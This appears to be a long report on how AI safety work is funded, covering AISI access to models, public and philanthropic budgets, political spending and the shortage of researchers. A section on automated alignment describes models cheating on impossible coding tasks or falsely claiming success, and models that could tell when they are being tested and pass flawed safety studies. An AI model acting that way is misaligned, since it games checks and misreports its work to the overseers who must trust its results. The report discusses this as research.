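AISI's most valuable support in kind is access to models before release, but it has no legal right to that access and depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

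A parliamentary committee wants to replace this goodwill with law. It has proposed a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training and block releases (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of this power by letting it demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. With such a law, Britain could stop an American company from selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to make the company share a model that the White House wanted to keep in the United States.

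Governments can also turn safety research into binding standards and international agreements. In Irving's first days at AISI, officials asked for technical advice on the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that 16 AI companies signed in May 2024. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some governments listen only to other governments. When AISI presented work by METR or Apollo alongside its own, foreign officials took more notice than they would have of either group alone. AISI also works closely with the security services, which have information about threats that nonprofits can't get.

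Governments can fund research for decades, as they have done with particle physics, but it is too early to know whether they will do the same for AI safety. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). DSIT's plan runs to March 2030, a longer period than almost any donor's grant covers.

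### What holds them back

Pay is the most obvious problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", which might attract people who wouldn't spend a career in government. Buying from outside firms isn't easy either. The trade association techUK complains that the design of government contracts is a persistent barrier.

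Changes of government have done more damage in the United States than in Britain. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer reports that CAISI still tests models but has little influence, a problem that another $10 million wouldn't fix.

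AISI has survived under three prime ministers. Computer Weekly reports that AISI moved from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet when the government changed in July 2026. The move could give the institute more influence, but it also puts it closer to day-to-day politics.

AISI's work has also become more closely tied to national security. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* emphasises weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. An institute judged on how it handles these threats might neglect the possibility that future AI systems will have goals of their own. But the change didn't end AISI's interest in alignment, since it launched the Alignment Project five months later.

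### Why Geoffrey Irving's team left

Irving left AISI in 2026 and co-founded Resolution with researchers from AISI's alignment team, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Irving's stated reason for leaving was family, not government pay or bureaucracy, as Irving's partner was better off living in the United States. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* calls the institute a favourite job and says government friction there had fallen in many ways. AISI was less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when Irving joined.

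The group started Resolution to bring several kinds of theory into one organization, with a lot of money for automation. They also wanted to stay outside the AI companies so that they could speak freely if alignment turned out to be very hard. These reasons weren't complaints about government either.

Money may still have made the move easier. Resolution's lowest advertised salary in Berkeley, $236,000, is higher than the top of AISI's 2025 range, about $193,000. Resolution's $160 million grant equals two years of AISI's entire planned budget. A government department would probably have found it very hard to justify spending that much on one alignment team.

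Irving thinks some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some just because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. Alignment theory mostly seems to be the second kind, so a nonprofit can do it about as well. Testing unreleased models and advising ministers would be much harder to move to a nonprofit.

### Has government money overtaken philanthropy?

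Government and philanthropic funding for the field were probably close in 2023, although one account has government money overtaking philanthropy around then. Governments announced more than donors did that year because of Britain's £100 million taskforce. But if Britain spent that money over two years, it came to about $62 million a year, less than the roughly $76 million that the two largest donors gave. The donors' grants often covered several years too, which would lower their annual figure.

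The table estimates what the main current programmes are worth per year. Where the length of a programme is unclear, it uses a guess.

| Programme | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Four years from April 2026 | $80 million |
| Alignment Project | About £30 million | Two years (a guess) | $20 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | About £59 million | Four years (a guess) | $20 million |
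| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | $7 million |
| EU AI Office evaluations | $9.8 million | Three years (a guess) | $3 million |

These add up to $140 million. The sum leaves out smaller programmes, but it includes OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project and probably counts AISI's share twice. Adding the other $45 million for AI at NIST, and AISI's extra £120 million spread over three years, would bring it to about $240 million. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments alone are worth about $500 million of work a year, roughly twice that, so donors are well ahead of governments.

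Governments would catch up only if alignment research were defined much more broadly. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years (UK government), or about $530 million a year. Some of that research will help make AI safer, but most is for other purposes. The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI together provide about $40 million a year specifically for alignment research, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2025.

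## What does it cost to influence AI policy?

Lobbying the US government about AI is cheap compared with alignment research, but election campaigns are expensive. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. A political network that Anthropic helps to fund spent $15 million on a single congressional primary that June, which its candidate lost. The same amount would pay for ten alignment researchers for three years.

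Funders who care about alignment also pay for policy work because laws can do things that grants can't, such as making every AI company test its models. That requirement would stop companies from leaving safety work to their rivals, and it would bring new customers to testing firms such as Apollo Research. Politicians also control public money. If a $5 million campaign persuaded Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $20 million a year, as one House bill proposes, the extra funding would equal the campaign's cost within six months. But campaigns often fail, and CAISI might spend little of the extra money on alignment.

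### The price of a fellow, a lobbyist and a race

Policy researchers work out what the rules should be, for instance how a regulator could check a company's safety claims. If a fellow at a Washington think tank earns $120,000 a year, and benefits, management and office space add a third, the fellow costs $160,000 a year. That is less than half the cost of a junior alignment researcher, mainly because policy fellows need little compute. Astralis and Macroscopic offered policy grants of $100,000 to $2 million in 2026. The smallest would pay for one fellow for seven months, and the largest for a dozen fellows for a year.

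Lobbyists press officials over particular laws. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, and that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000. Anthropic's figure works out to about $17,000 a month, so a small group could probably hire a Washington firm for roughly that much, though prices may have risen since.

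Changing who holds office costs much more. The largest network backed by the AI industry spent $37.3 million on 50 congressional races, an average of about $750,000 each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings. Two races took more than a third of the money, and the other 48 averaged about $500,000.

### What one donor can do with $10 million

US tax law treats these kinds of work very differently. Suppose an employee of an AI company paid almost nothing for shares that are now worth $10 million, and has owned them for several years. If the employee sold them, federal capital gains tax of up to 23.8% would leave about $7.6 million.

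If the employee gives the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays that tax. The employee can also deduct the $10 million from taxable income, which saves up to about $3.5 million more. But the charity may not support or oppose any candidate, and it may lobby only within limits. It can choose to have its lobbying limit set by a fixed scale, which is 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spent $10 million in a year could spend $650,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact lawmakers.

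A lot of policy work doesn't count as lobbying, so these limits don't apply to it. A charity could spend the whole $10 million advising agencies on their regulations and publishing fair analyses of bills, even if the analyses reach firm conclusions.

A private foundation generally can't lobby, and it can't earmark a grant for lobbying. But it can give a charity money for general support and let the charity decide how much of its own budget to spend on lobbying.

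A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, can lobby without limit. It can also work on elections as long as this isn't most of what it does, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains. It doesn't have to name its donors. Donors can't deduct their gifts, though those who give shares still avoid capital gains tax.

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Brennan Center traces this freedom to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Super PACs must name their donors, but if the donor is a social welfare organisation, the public may never learn who supplied the money. The tax code treats a gift of shares to a political committee as a sale, so the donor also owes capital gains tax.

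The table shows what each choice costs the employee, compared with selling the shares and keeping the money. It excludes state taxes and assumes the employee earns enough to use the whole deduction.

| Recipient | Money delivered | Cost to the donor | Cost per dollar delivered | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | $10 million | $4.1 million | 41 cents | Within limits | None |
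| Social welfare organisation | $10 million | $7.6 million | 76 cents | Unlimited | Less than half its work |
| Super PAC | $7.6 million | $7.6 million | $1 | Not its purpose | Unlimited |

At the same personal cost, the employee can give almost two and a half times as much money to research as to a super PAC. Anthropic also matches its staff's charitable pledges, which makes the difference larger.

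An employee who has already put shares into a donor-advised fund can use them to support lobbying but not to help elect anyone, because the charity that runs the account can't give to candidates or super PACs. The law lets it give to a social welfare organisation for charitable work, with extra checks, but many of these charities refuse. The usual route is a general grant to a charity that lobbies within its legal limits. That charity can also pass money to a social welfare organisation, but whatever the organisation spends on lobbying then counts towards the charity's own limit.

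Some people at AI companies have donated anyway. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists a $1 million gift from Dario Amodei to a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, gave a total of $600,000 to that super PAC and two related ones.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who together gave $25 million.

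The network has raised much less than it announced. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed counted $80.8 million in the filings for the whole election cycle. Some of the gap may be donations to the network's social welfare organisation, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. Some of it was probably never paid. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

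Two former members of Congress set up a rival network, Public First, to support stricter rules. The network centres on a social welfare organisation, Public First Action, and has three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the group's own total at the end of June. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

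| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80.8 million in federal filings | Over $80 million by 30 June by its own count, then $20 million from Anthropic |
| Spent in total | At least $54 million | More than $63 million by its own count |
| Spent on urging votes for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
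| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

The totals are much higher than the spending on federal candidates because they can include state races, issue ads, staff and donations to other committees. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

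Anthropic says in its July announcement (2026) that neither of its gifts can be used to influence an election. Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its super PACs by the end of September, and it had raised more than that from other donors. But Anthropic's gifts still make election spending easier. They pay for public education that other donors would otherwise have had to fund, and they raise the amount the organisation can legally spend on elections, because each dollar it spends on non-political work allows it to spend almost a dollar on political work.

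Meta concentrated on state elections, where races are cheaper and lawmakers were writing many of the AI rules it worried about. It put $65 million into four committees but took back $25 million during the summer, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Its California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. Another group, Innovation Council Action, was supposed to spend $100 million supporting Donald Trump's AI policies, but Transformer found no record of it spending anything on federal elections.

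Even the federal filings have gaps. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges in a complaint that Leading the Future's two party arms routed nearly all their payments through shell companies. If so, the public can see which candidates the network supported but not who did the work it paid for.

### What did the spending achieve?

Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence that its spending changed election results, because many of its candidates were almost certain to win. If candidates like these won 90% of the time without any help, 43 of the 48 would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Supporting a safe candidate doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may make that candidate more willing to listen to a lobbyist later.

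Primaries are a better test because fewer people vote and many voters have never heard of the candidates. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, nearly half of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one in that race, but Bores lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept out a particular opponent but probably didn't gain a vote for its position.

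Its real aim may have been to frighten other politicians who were thinking of regulating AI. That seems to have backfired, at least at first. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at its rival's spending.

Public First did better in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary. She won so narrowly that the money could easily have decided the result. In Florida it spent about the same amount helping Scott Singer win a Republican primary, including $740,000 attacking one of his opponents, as Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows. Singer then lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

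Republicans and the AI industry did badly in the general election. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future and a related committee spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won many races that neither network was involved in, so the result reflects the national mood more than either network's methods.

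Many voters wouldn't have known that AI money was involved. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs on both sides used bland names and ran advertisements that never mentioned AI. A candidate who wins with this kind of help has no mandate from voters on AI, and may not agree with the donors either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million helping Byron Donalds to become governor of Florida, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

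Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which gives the industry a large advantage that election results don't show. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Leading the Future needs only enough allies to stop a bill at one of these stages. Public First has to get a bill through all of them, and the ten winners it backed won't be enough for that.

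### Lobbying in Washington

Company lobbying disclosures are easier to interpret than campaign spending, but they cover every subject a company lobbies on. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts 2025 spending at $26.3 million for Meta, $17.9 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet and $9.4 million for Microsoft. Much of that spending was unrelated to AI. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work alone that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

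Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less on lobbying than the largest technology companies but are catching up quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half was about 0.02% of its revenue and about 1% of the rough estimate of its spending on compute for safety work.

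Safety groups almost certainly spend less than the AI companies, partly because of the tax rules. A charity that uses the fixed scale can't spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, whatever its size. Anthropic spent more than twice that in one quarter. Groups that want to lobby more need a social welfare organisation and donors who will give up the tax deduction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one such group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic supports some new rules and outspends OpenAI, but the independent safety groups are small by comparison.

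The totals don't show what a company asked for. OpenAI lobbied on security tests for its most advanced models, oversight of AI safety, and protection from antitrust law when rivals share information. A company could lobby for stronger or weaker rules on any of these, and its disclosure would look much the same.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Leading the Future argues that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies and help China. This is partly right, since a small company would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules. But if Congress overrode state laws without passing strong ones of its own, there might be hardly any rules left.

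Anthropic wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors. Anthropic replies that its concern is genuine. Both could be true, because a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. The criticism is weaker for rules that apply only to frontier models, because the other companies developing them are mostly rich too.

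In October 2026, safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint, that a confidential bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was too weak. Politico had published the bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of behaving like any other company in a race, thought some of the wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than the main proposal in Congress in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

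Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended its wider record. Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's safety law than the one that passed. In June, Amodei had publicly called for giving the government the power to block releases, which few others in the industry would do. Anthropic also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

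Amodei's record is good evidence that Anthropic isn't simply against regulation, but it doesn't answer Calvin's point about the courts. An official who suspected a new model of deceiving its developers would have to prove that catastrophe was imminent, and alignment researchers don't yet have tests that could prove that.

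## Can the field turn more money into more research?

More money buys more alignment research, but funding is growing much faster than the number of people who can do the work. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the number of people in the field probably only doubled. Donors could spend some of the extra money on AI agents, but people still have to check the agents' work.

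### Is money the limit?

Mowshowitz first helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in 2021, when good applications were hard to find. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 even more, many from groups that were outgrowing what the fund could give them. This suggests the field could put more money to use immediately.

Coefficient Giving, however, says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on what it does. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten suggested that small donors consider political candidates and partisan groups, because billionaires were already paying for most of the obvious opportunities. Access to frontier models also limits research, because AI companies can refuse it no matter how much researchers offer to pay.

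Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on who is asking for money. A group that Coefficient Giving knows and trusts can get tens of millions of dollars, while one that it can't fund, or hasn't had time to look at, has to compete for much smaller sums elsewhere.

### How many people are there?

A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The researcher used web searches and an AI research tool to find 115 organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. An earlier count by the same researcher found about 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of around 40% a year.

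The total is rough, with errors in both directions. It counts only 40 technical people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, leaves out many Chinese groups, and misses academics who don't call their work AI safety. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. But the list also includes Apart Research twice, and a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people said only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

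Dividing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion of 2026 commitments by 1,100 people gives about $900,000 each. Many of the grants last several years and also pay for compute, offices and future hires, so this figure isn't a salary. About 250 of the 1,100 worked for AI companies or governments, which pay their own staff. Leaving them out and spreading the money over two years gives just under $600,000 per person per year, from one donor. That is still a lot for a field in which many people do policy work and need little compute.

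### Which people are scarce?

Young researchers are plentiful. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026). Of these, 1,059 passed the early screening, about 120 received offers and 108 accepted, so mentors turned down almost nine in ten applicants at the last stage. By one estimate, fellowships across the field will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier.

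MATS says 75% of the people it trained before 2026 now work in the field, though less selective programmes probably do worse. But if even half of 2026's fellows wanted jobs, there would be far too few experienced people to manage them. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. Employers therefore hired only juniors who needed very little supervision. AI made this worse, because it could already do some of the simpler work a junior might have started with.

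Training more people requires the same senior researchers. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a programme twice as large would need about 100 more mentors. Resolution has said its hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced founders. That hiring could also make mentoring scarcer. Resolution doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits this might leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities.

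There are even fewer grantmakers. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. If donors give the roughly $1.6 billion they expect to in 2026, each grantmaker will have to direct an average of about $26 million to $53 million. Grantmakers short of time sometimes reject good proposals or leave them waiting. They can also make fewer, larger grants, which distributes the money but favours organisations that already have experienced managers.

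Coefficient Giving has trouble filling grantmaking jobs. It extended a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It now also trains junior grantmakers through MATS. They will help investigate grants and plan new organisations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. But a good technical grantmaker usually understands the research well enough to do some of it, so hiring one can leave the field with one fewer researcher.

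More grantmakers help only if there are good projects to fund. Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. So Coefficient Giving now tries to create organisations as well as choose between existing ones.

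### Creating new groups

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, is its largest attempt to do this. The smallest grants give a team 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, but a team whose work is going well can apply for a larger grant after three months. Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls talent the most important constraint. It also warns that some ideas would work better as a new team inside an existing organisation, which wouldn't need another chief executive. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission, so the shortage of grantmakers may limit this programme too.

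Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract staff from AI companies. The field gains a person when an engineer who was building more capable models leaves to start a safety group, but it gains much less when an alignment researcher leaves Anthropic to do similar work at a nonprofit. That researcher may also lose access to Anthropic's models.

Other programmes create new groups. The incubator Catalyze Impact has introduced 11 organisations, including Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay aligned when they run for days or weeks. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. This approach is promising because it brings in experienced people from another field instead of competing for the few senior alignment researchers.

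Experienced outsiders find it hard to move into AI safety, though. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology and operations. They called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. Helping such people move might be a cheaper way to find managers than offering salaries high enough to hire them away from other safety groups.

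### Buying tokens instead

If AI agents can do alignment research, donors can fund more of it by buying tokens, without waiting years for people to gain experience. Ten busy agents cost about as much per year as one research leader at Resolution. Resolution thinks using agents for this research is becoming practical because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run experiments. AI has also settled well-known mathematical problems. For example, it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

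Theory may suit AI agents particularly well. A thousand agents could try to prove the same theorem in a formal language, and a computer could discard the failed proofs. If a theory predicts how a model will change during training, agents can also train a small model to test the prediction, and discard the theory if the prediction is wrong.

But a computer can check only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For example, agents might prove that a debate between two AIs leads to honest answers if a human judge can recognise a false step. The proof could be valid and still not apply to real debates, because Beth Barnes found that judges often can't recognise the false step. Someone has to choose assumptions that resemble real AI systems. Resolution thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI doesn't yet have the best researchers' judgement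 about what to prove. It also expects to use a lot of informal mathematics, which a computer can't check in this way.

Even so, checking assumptions is much less work than checking everything. A proof hundreds of pages long might depend on two pages of definitions, which an expert can read carefully.

### The case against automated alignment

Some of Resolution's founders helped to write the most detailed case against relying on automation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, argues that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even without deliberately sabotaging the research.

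In one imagined scenario, each generation of AI helps researchers estimate the probability that the next one is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company releases the new model, which then helps assess its successor. A mistake in an early assessment could therefore affect every later one.

**Some of the work is very hard to judge.** Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to infer how it would behave from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. People are often bad at such judgements, and agents trained on human feedback will learn the same mistakes.

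**The usual way of correcting mistakes may come too late.** Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers might not discover a mistake until a misaligned AI is released.

**AI agents' mistakes may be harder to spot than people's.** Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested. Agents produce so much work that reviewers may rush, and agents may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

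**Many studies can be wrong for the same reason.** Suppose a misaligned model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety studies. If the studies are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that lets the model through, that chance rises to about 10%, a hundred times higher. Paying for another hundred studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Agents copied from one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

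**Neither of the main remedies is ready.** One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope they do equally well on hard ones, but researchers can't confirm that they do without a way to judge the hard tasks. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier pieces, perhaps by having two AIs debate it. Some of the pieces will still require judgement, and existing methods provide no way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

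Most of this is argument rather than measurement, and nobody knows how often careful reviewers would miss a serious error. But AI companies have found some of the behaviour the argument describes. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Reviewers can easily catch this when they know the task is impossible, but in alignment research they often won't know the right answer.

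Computer-checked proofs avoid many of these errors, but they don't show whether the assumptions are right or what conclusion a large body of evidence supports overall. Resolution acknowledges these limits and isn't confident that automation will work in time.

### Why checking has to grow too

Suppose a group spends $5 million a year on agents that produce 1,000 results, and employs ten researchers at $400,000 each to check them. A fifth of the results have a serious flaw. A careful check catches 90% of the flawed results, while a check that takes half as long catches 60%. The researchers never reject a sound result.

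| | Total cost | Results checked | Sound results accepted | Flawed results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | $9 million | 1,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Twice the tokens, same checkers | $14 million | 1,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Twice the tokens, rushed checks | $14 million | 2,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Twice the tokens and twice the checkers | $18 million | 2,000 | 1,600 | 40 |

Doubling only the tokens adds $5 million to the cost but no useful output, because nobody has time to check the extra results. Rushing the checks makes each accepted result look cheaper, but the group then accepts eight times as many flawed results. To double its output at the same quality, the group has to double both parts of its budget and find ten more experienced researchers, who are scarce in the field.

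If software could reliably check three quarters of the results automatically, the original ten researchers could handle 4,000 a year. An AI reviewer might help with the rest, but it could miss the same errors the research agent missed, particularly if both used the same model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. They also suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers to measure how many the reviewers catch. A donor could pay for that test before buying billions of tokens.

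### Spend now or save?

The case for spending now is strongest if there is very little time left. In November 2026, Rodriguez warned in *It's still up to us in 2027* that humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, when AI companies might have models that nobody can control. Rodriguez admits that there may be more time. But if the warning is right, a new group that spends six months hiring will have at most a year left for research. In that case, donors should give existing teams as much money as they can use immediately. A five-year programme to turn students into senior researchers would finish too late.

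Saving makes more sense if there are 15 years left, because future researchers will know more and have better tools. A donor earning 7% a year would turn $100 million into about $114 million in two years. If a dollar bought as much research then as now, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of the money coming too late were below about 13%. If better agents made each dollar twice as useful, that limit would rise to about 56%.

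Some spending shouldn't wait even if there is plenty of time. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. Training early also helps because new researchers can later train others. If every senior researcher trained another every five years, 100 would become 800 in 15 years, which is growth of about 15% a year, twice the return on the donor's savings.

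Tokens are different because a research group can buy them the day it needs them, and they will probably produce better work next year. A donor who expects a long wait could therefore pay for mentors, managers and grantmakers now and save most of the token budget for later. One who expects only a year or two should buy tokens now as well, as long as people and computers can check the resulting work.

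Savings held in AI shares could also lose most of their value. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Donors can sell shares early to avoid this risk without having to spend the proceeds straight away.

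## Does the source of money change what is studied and reported?

In biology and medicine, good studies suggest that the terms of a grant change what scientists try, and that drug trials paid for by the manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. The evidence from AI safety is weaker. Some topics grew or shrank along with their funding, but they also became more or less promising, so it is hard to tell how much the funding mattered. The firmest evidence comes from contracts, some of which forbid outside evaluators from publishing certain results.

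Money can change research in four ways: funders choose some projects over others, researchers adapt their proposals to what they think funders want, employers decide what their staff may work on and publish, and people leave topics that don't pay. A shortage of papers on alignment theory could come from any of these, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a new donor would help a theorist whom other donors had rejected, but not an employee whose manager had blocked a paper.

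### Evidence from biology and medicine

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people rather than projects. It supports them for about five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specified projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving when grants come up for renewal.

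The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not HHMI funding. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI's scientists, then compared each person's work before and after the appointments. HHMI's scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

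This is fairly good evidence of causation, but HHMI picked scientists it expected to do well, and its reviewers may have noticed things that a publication record doesn't show. HHMI also gave more money and prestige, so the study doesn't show whether long, forgiving grants would work as well without them. Most AI safety grants last one to three years. A donor who wants unusual ideas has some reason to offer five years, though longer grants appeal less to anyone who expects AI to transform society before they end.

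*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that it takes a lot of money to move scientists to a new topic. NIH sometimes sets aside money for a subject it has chosen and asks for applications. Myers measured how close each subject was to each scientist's earlier work, then estimated how much more money it took to get a scientist to apply for a grant on a more distant subject. An early draft of the paper estimated that a fairly small change, one standard deviation on this measure, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

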